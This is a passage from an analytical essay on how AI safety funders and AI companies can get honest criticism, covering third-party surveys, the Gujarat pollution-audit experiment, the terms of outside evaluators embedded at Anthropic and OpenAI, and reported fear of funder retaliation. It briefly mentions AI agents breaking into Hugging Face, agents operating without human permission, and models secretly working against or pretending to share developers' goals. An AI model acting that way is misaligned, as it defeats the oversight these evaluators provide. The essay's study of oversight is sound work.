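People may dismiss criticism of their work even when they don't know who wrote it. In the first *BMJ* trial, authors rated the reviews of their own papers without seeing the reviewers' names. They gave an average of 2.65 out of 5 to reviews that recommended rejection and 3.20 to the rest. The editors, who had less at stake, rated the two groups almost equally, at 3.04 and 3.14. Programme officers may likewise underrate anonymous criticism of their own grants, and they cannot correct for this by considering how much the critic knows. If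 someone calls a testing project worthless on an unsigned form, the officer can't tell whether the critic is the best engineer in the field or has never run such a test.

Anonymous criticism could also come from a rival. Grantees of the same foundation compete for its money, and one could use an anonymous form to disparage another's project before a renewal. There was little open hostility in the psychiatry journal's reviews. On a scale where 1 was abusive and 5 excellent, unnamed reviewers scored 4.27 for tone and named ones 4.51. But a rival has good reason to write politely, and the unnamed reviewers' higher rate of rejection could reflect candour, carelessness or competition. When a review is signed, a foundation officer can see that the critic runs a competing group and discount her opinion. An anonymous form could ask her to declare such a conflict, but an honest answer would help identify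 her, and nobody could detect a false one.

A determined critic can also respond more than once. If a foundation receives five similar complaints about a programme through an open online form, they could come from five grantees or from one. The usual protection is to give each grantee a link that works only once. Whoever sends out the links could keep a record of who received which one, so grantees would have to trust that person not to check who wrote what.

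## Letting an outside body collect the feedback

A foundation could give the links, and the record of who received them, to an outside body. This is a form of third-party administration, in which a body other than the funder chooses the respondents, asks the questions, holds the data or publishes the result. If the foundation's staff don't understand a complaint, the outside body can also put their question to the critic and bring back her answer without her name, which isn't possible with a fully anonymous form.

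### Six powers

A foundation can call a survey independent even if it has given up very little control over it. Suppose Orla's foundation chooses a firm from three bids to survey its grantees. The foundation pays the firm, supplies the list of names and receives a private report. The firm promises not to reveal who said what. Control is then divided as follows.

| Power | Who has it | What could go wrong |
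|---|---|---|
| Choosing the administrator | Foundation | It picks a firm known for gentle reports |
| Paying | Foundation | The firm softens its summary to win the next contract |
| Picking respondents | Foundation | The list leaves out former grantees and rejected applicants |
| Holding identities | Firm | Staff press the firm for a name |
| Editing or blocking publication | Foundation | Nobody outside sees a bad result |
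| Checking accuracy | Nobody | The firm drops the harshest comments and nobody notices |

The firm has one of the six powers, the one Orla cares about most because it affects whether her programme officer learns what she wrote. A donor who reads the published report should care more about the other five. If the foundation publishes only the surveys that went well, the donor will see only favourable results, even if every grantee answered honestly and the firm kept every name secret.

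A fixed rule can sometimes replace an outside body. For example, the Grantee Perception Report goes to all of a year's grantees, so the foundation cannot leave out one it knows is critical. Before anyone has answered, a foundation could also promise to publish the results.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on how much these powers matter comes from audits of polluting factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

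Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Even so, auditors, plants and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

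The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this might happen but not where.
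4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants. The auditors there did not expect this, and the results did not affect their pay.

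Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

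Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that even within the same firm, reports were more truthful at plants in the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is encouraging for a small research field, which could not easily find a second set of experts.

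The experiment cannot show which part of the new system produced the results, because every treated plant got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings. Repeated readings would do little if plants could still choose auditors known for leniency, and assigning auditors at random would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. They also found some evidence, though not from the randomized comparison, that the accuracy bonuses helped. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, the regulator adopted random assignment and accuracy checks in January 2015.

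Foundations could copy the first two parts fairly easily. AI safety funders could pay into a common pool, and a body that none of them controlled could pick a survey firm at random and pay it a fixed fee. A pool of $500,000 a year would be less than 0.03% of what these funders expect to give in 2026. A lottery needs several competent candidates, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Many survey firms could ask grantees whether their money arrived on time, but far fewer people could interview Orla about the balance between testing AI systems and securing them, and many of those people are grantees themselves.

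Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish a plant after a bad report, whereas a foundation usually receives criticism of its own work and decides how to respond. The foundation's main donors could take the regulator's place by asking the survey firm to send them the full results directly.

### Checking opinions

Gujarat's auditors measured smoke and wastewater, but a survey firm can only record what people are willing to tell it. If Orla gives her estimate of AI risk as 5% instead of 1% because she is worried about her grant, even an honest firm will report 5%.

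A foundation could check the firm by having a second firm contact a random 20% of the respondents and compare their answers with the first firm's data. If the first firm had altered the answers of 20 out of 200 respondents, rechecking 40 respondents would expose at least one alteration 99% of the time. But the second firm would not discover that Orla had shaded her answer, because she would have the same reason to give it again.

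Her honesty is easier to check on questions that time will settle. Suppose the survey asks whether a leading AI company will disclose the theft of a model by the end of next year. Orla thinks the chance is 40%, and her programme officer has put it at 10%. The administrator pays each expert $1,000, minus $1,000 times the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the theft happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she answers 40%, she expects to lose

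0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.4)² = 0.24,

or $240. If she copies her officer and answers 10%, she expects to lose $330. Honesty therefore earns her $90 more on average.

This deals with one cause of the yes-men problem. Nobody has to judge the forecasts by the officer's impression, so experts have a reason to work hard on them instead of guessing what he thinks.

A $90 reward does much less to counter the fear of losing funding. The director gets $700,000 a year from one funder. If agreeing with that funder lowered her chance of losing the grant by 1 in 7,800, it would be worth about $90 to her. The administrator would still have to keep her forecast confidential.

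Modest distortions in forecasts also take a long time to detect. If experts give an average of 30% for events that happen 20% of the time, about 80 independent questions would have to resolve before the gap could be distinguished from chance. And an expert who is honest about next year's thefts may still skew her estimate of a catastrophe within twenty years, since no one can score that estimate in time to be useful.

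Replications would give quicker answers on some scientific questions. The administrator could ask experts to predict whether the main results of 50 AI safety papers would hold if another team repeated the work, then pay for replications of ten papers chosen at random. As in Gujarat, nobody would know in advance which answers would be checked. If a foundation's grantees overrated one another's results by more than independent experts did, that would be good evidence that they were biased in one another's favour, though the bias could be sincere. Somebody would have to commission the replications, since none of the papers in Navaie's small sample cited an independent one.

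An administrator could also put a serious, known mistake into one of the proposals it sends out for review and check which reviewers report it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical scheme, proposed by Rahman, in which an employer randomly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports the change. To test for deference, the administrator could tell a random half of the reviewers that the foundation likes the proposal. If 50% of that half pointed out the mistake, compared with 70% of the rest, the difference would suggest that some reviewers had deferred to the foundation. With 40 reviewers in each half, however, even a 20-point gap would fall just short of statistical significance. Reviewers might also resent the trick, and in a small field it would probably work only once.

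None of these methods would settle whether the foundation spends too much on testing. The administrator could ask for forecasts of some facts relevant to the dispute, such as how often thieves steal models or how often tests catch dangerous behaviour. But experts who agreed on all these forecasts could still disagree about how to spend the money.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently given outside evaluators more access to their internal systems, and the published terms show which powers a large organisation is willing to give up. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, has worked under several sets of terms this year. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed similar terms in *Review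 of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed part of the company's August report. Anthropic could veto the review and redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced different terms on 15 October. Six METR employees would work with company equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic could require some redactions but could not veto their reports. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Their terms differ, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in unusual detail.

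| Power | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Paying | Donors pay METR; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | OpenAI pays no fee but covers computing and equipment |
| Picking what to examine | METR, with access similar to an employee's | Transluce, within limits; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
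| Editing or blocking publication | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Disclosing restrictions | METR may say whether redactions affected important findings | Transluce may say whether restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Checking accuracy | Outsiders cannot check redacted evidence | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report |

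The right to disclose restrictions has already proved useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table describing important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Without that disclosure, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was all there was.

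METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. An evaluator can therefore publish an unwelcome finding while working in the company's offices. Readers can't easily judge who was right, though. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't examine that evidence themselves.

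Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the arrangement's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

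This rule can prevent errors, because an employee may be wrong about a project she knows only slightly. It also gives the company some control over its employees' testimony. If Orla's foundation had the same right, her complaint about its strategy might appear only as a note that the foundation had declined to confirm something. OpenAI's employees may be cautious anyway, because the company dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute over sensitive information.

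Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The possibility of such an offer could give an evaluator's owners a reason to please the company, though Goodfire's refusal suggests it values staying separate.

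In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), AI safety researchers said the programme fell far short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The assessors may also have to wait before they publish, since Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems first. A delay is sensible if a report describes a security hole that attackers could use, but it also lets a company announce the repair along with the fault.

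### Depending on access instead of money

An evaluator can refuse a company's money and still have a lot to lose by offending it. METR relies on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. In August it reported commitments of around $71 million over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. The supporters it names include Longview, Astralis, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but not Coefficient Giving. METR's budget does not depend on the companies it evaluates, except for substantial free use of their models.

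An outside evaluator's work can depend on a company for access, and the measure of dependence used for grants, s(1 − r), applies here too. If three of an evaluator's ten studies a year require access to one company's internal systems, s is 0.3. A group that loses a grant may find another donor, but no other company can provide access to this one's unreleased models, so r is zero. If the company shuts the evaluator out, it loses 30% of its studies. It might later lose money too, if donors were supporting it because of its work inside companies.

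METR has been open about the effects of this dependence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate without human permission. The companies could not veto the report, but they could withdraw from the pilot without METR disclosing it, so readers cannot know whether other companies took part and left. METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, which was partly why it offered silent withdrawal and contested relatively few redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

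METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator might leave out weak claims no matter who was paying. But an evaluator with nothing to lose might have judged some of those claims strong enough to publish.

Working with several companies partly protects METR, since it could continue at the others if one shut it out. The protection is weaker if companies watch how an evaluator treats their competitors, because a harsh report on one could make the next more reluctant to let the evaluator in. The companies need evaluators too. Anthropic has publicly promised to host them, and expelling METR after a critical report would look bad. How much that restrains a company is uncertain, and a reader of the pilot report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

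Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of those companies' staff. Anthropic's announcement requires evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess. METR meets the financial requirement more easily than the operational one.

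Pilot projects make access like a grant that needs renewing. Transluce's first assessment at OpenAI lasts six weeks, and the two organisations plan to follow it in early 2027 with a larger one that would give Transluce broader access. They have not settled the details, so Transluce may be finishing its first report while it negotiates the terms of the second assessment, much as Orla might be answering a survey while her foundation considers renewing her grant.

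A legal right of access would reduce this dependence. Plants in Gujarat could not lawfully avoid an audit by falling out with an auditor, because the regulator could close plants that failed to submit a report and cut off their water and electricity. Only about 70% of the plants in the experiment submitted a report each year, so the law also needed enforcement.

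## Reports of fear and of open disagreement in AI safety

Nobody has tested how candid AI safety grantees are with an experiment like those on factory auditors and journal reviewers. The evidence is mostly testimony from people who have described their own fear or someone else's, and from funders who have pointed to people they paid despite disagreeing with them.

### "Democratising Risk"

In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk research, which studies dangers, including advanced AI, that could cause humanity to die out or permanently lose its potential. They argued that the field lacked rigorous and safe methods and relied on a single outlook, which they called the techno-utopian approach. Both worked in the field, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

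When they released the paper, Cremer wrote that it had lost them friends, collaborators and mentors. The paper was in its 28th version, and more than 20 reviewers had read drafts, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. Some readers, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared the paper would offend important funders. They said privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

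Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. Cremer later wrote that she had asked the scholars for evidence and found their reasons unconvincing, and that her own experience with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. She was more worried that some of the frightened people had influence over junior researchers' grants and jobs. People who depended on Open Philanthropy might act on the fear even if it was unfounded.

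This is evidence for premise 2, which concerns what people expect, but not evidence that Open Philanthropy punished anyone. It also shows how fear can harm a critic without any action by the funder. Suppose a junior researcher thinks that publishing a paper carries a 0.5% risk that a foundation will cut her funding and a 5% risk that her nervous director will let her contract lapse. If the foundation convinces her that it tolerates critics, her estimate of the total risk falls only from about 5.5% to 5%. To reduce the risk much further, the foundation would have to convince the director too.

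Some objections to the paper concerned its quality. A commenter who was about to join Open Philanthropy's staff, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that people can support the writing of a critique and still think its arguments are weak. Cremer and Kemp had asked for reviews, and a reviewer who found the paper lacking in rigour was doing what they had asked. Cremer replied that all their reviewers had been critical, but that only effective altruists who were upset by the paper had complained about its academic standard or told them it wasn't "loving enough". Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because she and Kemp protected the reviewers' identities. A reviewer could also have both sincerely disliked the paper and feared losing funding.

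The commenter also doubted that the authors' employers had much to fear. The Future of Humanity Institute had received steady grants from Open Philanthropy, and it seemed inconceivable to the commenter that one paper would end them. The Cambridge centre did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database. The commenter had worked for three years at a central effective altruist organisation, heard many private conversations among leaders and funders, and looked for a "smoking gun" without finding one.

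How much the missing smoking gun counts depends on how likely a real case would be to come to light. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% belief that retaliation is common. If it were common, she would expect a 40% chance of finding a documented case, since many victims would keep quiet or never learn why they lost a grant. If it were rare, she would expect a 5% chance. Finding no case lowers her belief to

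(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.21.

She should therefore worry somewhat less about retaliation, but the change is modest.

Critics had reason to fear other commenters as well as the loss of grants. One commenter made up a story about a researcher in Cremer's position that portrayed the researcher as an unmanageable activist with little original to offer. Someone using a pseudonym called this an attempt at character assassination, and refused to give a real name after seeing how the storyteller treated people in public. Cremer also reported that several people had privately thanked her and Kemp for a paper they would not have dared to write themselves. These people may have feared funders, other researchers or both.

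The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, replied that it pained him to hear that people had discouraged publication. He offered to fund or otherwise support in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas. This could reassure critics who needed money for a project, but it was less useful to those worried about their directors.

### The debate over "Doing EA Better"

About ten people published *Doing EA Better* anonymously in January 2023, having written most of it before FTX collapsed. They argued that effective altruists welcomed small corrections but not criticism of the movement's structure and basic assumptions, and that people withheld deeper criticism because they feared losing money or standing.

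The authors had cited pseudonymous posts, including their own, as evidence of the danger of speaking openly. A former researcher at one of the movement's main organisations asked for examples and objected that this evidence was circular, since anyone can publish under a pseudonym and then cite it as proof of danger. The authors answered that a chilling effect leaves few examples because frightened people don't publish, and that several readers said they had kept quiet for fear of losing access to funding and events.

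He gave counterexamples. A very young writer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had won rewards for a critique of the movement's views on economic growth. Three economists had recently argued in a well-received post that interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon, which contradicted much of the movement's research. The authors had suggested that he found criticism easy because he was well known and held orthodox views. He replied that he had never heard of the three economists before.

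These cases show that unknown people can contradict effective altruists on matters of fact and benefit from it. But *Doing EA Better* accused people of misusing money and having too much power, which an essay about interest rates does not do. Readers would also notice successful critics far more easily than those who gave up, so neither list of examples shows how often criticism is punished.

In another post from 2023, a writer observed that the movement's main forum contained few specific criticisms of Open Philanthropy, and invited readers to supply some. The writer argued that close ties to its staff seemed almost necessary for a grant in technical AI safety, and that the organisations with substantial funding were all in the San Francisco Bay Area. A reader replied with grant records showing that one group on the writer's list had received only $265,000 and that another, Anthropic, had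 no public grant. The reader also suggested that the personal ties could have an innocent cause, because safety researchers move to Berkeley to be near one another and then make friends with the grantmakers who live there. If the writer had complained only in private, the mistakes might not have been corrected.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to people who disagree with it

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, answered some of these suspicions in November 2024. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), he wrote that it was normal for grantees to disagree with the funder, and that it had funded hundreds of people who had major disagreements with fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risks. He linked to examples, including a grantee who doubted that AI posed catastrophic risks at all and grantees who advocated different and sometimes nearly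 opposite policies. He also warned against guessing why the funder had rejected an application, because most of the guesses he had heard were wrong.

If this is right, Open Philanthropy does not simply exclude people who doubt its premises. Orla believes the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1%. If her foundation had a similar record and she knew about it, she would have less reason to write 5% on a survey.

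The number of dissenters a funder supports does not show whether it treats them equally. For example, a funder might receive 10,000 applications, half of them from people who accept its premises, and support 1,700 of the 5,000 who agree with it and 300 of the 5,000 who don't. It could truthfully say that it had funded hundreds of dissenters, although applicants who agreed were nearly six times as likely to get a grant. To rule out such unequal treatment, Open Philanthropy would also need to report how many dissenters it had turned down.

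Disagreeing with a funder's premises is also different from criticising the funder. In the earlier calculation, a funder needed a record of about 420 critics, none of whom had lost a grant, to reassure its most dependent grantees. Muehlhauser's figure of hundreds might come close, but he was counting people who held different beliefs, not people who had publicly criticised Open Philanthropy and then had their grants renewed.

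Muehlhauser later posted a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had criticised leading AI companies. The list at first included two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded, and Muehlhauser acknowledged the error. The list showed that grantees were willing to attack powerful companies. But Muehlhauser thought these companies were creating enormous risks and that his grantees criticised them too rarely, so such criticism was unlikely to offend him.

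Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. He agreed in reply that Open Philanthropy seemed happy to work with its own strong critics. His best guess was that its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was less tolerant, and that public criticism of Moskovitz or Good Ventures could affect whether a recommended grant went through. He gave no example of a grant lost because of such criticism.

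### Paying for criticism

Some funders have paid people to disagree with them. In 2022, GiveWell ran the Change Our Mind Contest, which invited critiques of its cost-effectiveness estimates. Its own staff judged the entries and gave $20,000 to each of two winners. One winning entry examined GiveWell's analysis of programmes that make water safe to drink, and the other argued that GiveWell handled uncertainty badly. GiveWell expected the winning entries to improve some of its work. In 2023 it responded at length to the criticism about uncertainty but largely defended its existing approach.

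Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest in 2023 offered $225,000 for essays on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, would arrive and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe. A panel of Open Philanthropy employees judged essays by how much they informed the panel's thinking. Before the contest, the judges' estimates of the risk of catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Because the judges disagreed so widely, it would have been hard for an entrant to win by copying a single Open Philanthropy view.

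Several winners argued against views common in the field. The essay on interest rates shared first place and won $50,000. A second prize of $37,500 went to an essay arguing that there was less than a 1% chance that AI systems would, by default, pretend to share their developers' goals. The organisers said that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and sometimes liked a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. The organisers did not publish new estimates from the judges with the results, so readers cannot tell how much the winning essays changed anyone's mind.

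Judging essays this way partly reversed the incentive in the yes-men model, since entrants gained nothing by repeating what the judges already believed. But entrants still had to argue in ways the judges would find persuasive, and anyone challenging the judges' basic assumptions had to convince those same judges that the challenge was useful.

Prizes also encourage only some kinds of criticism. Neither contest was mainly about how the funder treated its grantees or whether it had too much power. A director who gets 70% of her budget from Open Philanthropy might be willing to enter an essay about interest rates but not to complain about a bad programme officer. The winners were also not a random sample of people with doubts, so the contests are better evidence that the funders wanted to hear some objections than that grantees felt free to raise all of them.

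### How a donor's preferences limited grants

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a few areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and by default not to enter new ones in the near term. It did not plan to fund research on whether digital minds could matter morally, a new area that Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in exploring. Alexander Berger, who announced the change for Open Philanthropy, apologised to the affected grantees and called the field's heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

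Habryka gave his explanation in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton. He claimed that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. By his account, a project that careful study would have shown to be safe for the donor's reputation could no longer be funded unless its safety was obvious, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided and invited Open Philanthropy to record its own. It declined but sent a written response, which they read at the end.

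Moskovitz had already disputed this kind of explanation when Good Ventures announced the change. He wrote that "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because grants also used up his energy, attention and political influence, and caused him stress. He felt responsible for what his money funded, even when someone else had made the decision. For example, people in San Francisco blamed him for backing a controversial district attorney, though he had not voted for the man. His only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported the district attorney.

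In both accounts, other people's reactions affected which projects Moskovitz would fund, but the accounts differ on his motive. The motive may matter less to a rejected applicant than whether she can find out which areas the funder won't support. Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving, so readers pieced one together from what they had heard. When someone asked Moskovitz for more detail, he replied that people used additional information to attack him, so he would "choose to be less legible instead".

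Public criticism can leave grantees with less information. If a donor stops explaining his decisions because explanations bring more attacks, applicants have to guess what he wants, and cautious ones will avoid anything that might displease him. Muehlhauser, for instance, confirmed that Good Ventures had reservations about some right-of-centre work on AI policy, but described the boundaries as fuzzy. He thought this should hardly affect anyone's plans, since other donors had millions of dollars for such work and good projects were scarce. Habryka thought it discouraged people from starting those projects. Both could be right about the money they had seen, because groups that were never started don't appear among a funder's rejected applications.

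These limits reduce the range of funded work without punishing anyone for criticism. Moskovitz did concede something closer to the fear in premise 2. After Habryka described how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect. He wrote that he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. A donor has little to gain from such an admission, but Moskovitz did not work in the office and was relying on Habryka's impression.

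The exchange was also an example of open disagreement. Habryka publicly told Moskovitz, his field's largest donor, that the donor's grants were quite bad for the world overall. Moskovitz kept replying, and the two discussed how to limit the damage. But Open Philanthropy had already cut its funding for most of Lightcone's programmes, so Habryka, like Packard's departing grantees, had less to lose than an organisation waiting for a renewal.

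Good Ventures later relaxed some of the limits. Berger reported in October 2025 that it was now open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects. He did not attribute this to criticism, and he expected the change to make little practical difference because Open Philanthropy now worked with more donors.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Safety researchers at AI companies depend on their employer, and a recent dispute shows how hard it can be to learn why someone lost a job. On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told CBS News that the three had broken its rules on confidential material and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

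A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In it they described their work and denied leaking a story about the company's models to the press.

| Researcher | Disputed conduct | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents | He was METR's technical contact, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for such work |
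| Balesni | Contact with other companies about keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring | Senior staff knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had permission, asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident |

Korbak also said that OpenAI had told him, orally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." OpenAI told Forlini that the three had committed a number of violations, but did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company said the dismissals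 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

Neither account gives outsiders enough detail to judge who is right. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding details, and the researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct well. Both sides could be partly right, since Korbak could have shared something a rule prohibited while doing a job that required him to share a great deal, especially if the rules were changing.

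Colleagues who don't know which rule he broke may avoid working with outside safety groups altogether. If OpenAI had published an exact rule, an engineer could follow it and keep talking to METR. Without one, she might stop answering evaluators' questions or leave a worry out of an email. Korbak and colleagues reported that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak, and asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They probably knew those coworkers well, but the report is second-hand and comes from people who had just lost their jobs.

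They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI did not end that work, and in November it named METR as one of its outside assessors. The access fell short of what OpenAI had promised earlier, though the shortfall could have had other causes.

Complaints about OpenAI's openness are older than this dispute. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, saw a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also thought the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what researchers could publish. Like the three researchers in 2026, he said this publicly after leaving.

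Some current employees take public positions. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing with hundreds of colleagues is safer than speaking alone, because a company cannot easily dismiss all of them. Grantees rarely have that protection. Redwood and Epoch, for example, could sign a joint criticism of Coefficient Giving, but it decides on each organisation's grant separately.

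Retaliation by a funder would also be harder to notice than retaliation by an employer. When OpenAI dismissed three people at once, reporters asked why, and the company had to answer. Grants often go unrenewed, and few people outside the organisation ask about it. A lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence that funders don't retaliate than it would be for employers.

### How many people are afraid?

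Nobody appears to have published a survey asking AI safety researchers whether they have held back criticism of a funder. The testimony shows that some people were afraid, but most of it does not include how many were not.

Cremer and Kemp's reviewers provide the closest thing to an estimate of how common this fear is. At least two of the roughly 20 reviewers, or about 10%, feared for funding. If the reviewers had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be 1% to 32%. But Cremer and Kemp had looked for sceptics, and more than two reviewers could well have been afraid.

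A survey could ask people about their colleagues instead of themselves. Epidemiologists use this approach, called the network scale-up method, to estimate the size of hidden groups, such as people who inject drugs. Suppose 100 safety researchers each know 60 others in the field, for a total of 6,000 acquaintances, with some people counted more than once. If they report that 480 of these acquaintances have told them about withholding a criticism for fear of a funder, the estimated share is 480 / 6,000 = 8%, or about 90 of the roughly 1,100 people who worked full time in the field in 2025.

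A respondent would reveal nothing about her own opinions, so even a very dependent grantee could answer fairly safely. But people do not confide in everyone they know. If a frightened researcher tells only one acquaintance in four, the true share is 32%, or about 350 people. The surveyors would need a separate estimate of how many acquaintances such researchers tell, and the survey would still miss anyone who had told nobody.

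## How much agreement among dependent experts proves

Someone who knew how many researchers hide their doubts would still have to work out how far to discount the group's agreement, as premise 5 requires. That depends on why agreement counts as evidence, which mathematicians have studied since the eighteenth century.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, independently of the others. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the majority's chance of being right then rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of 3, 75% in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 101.

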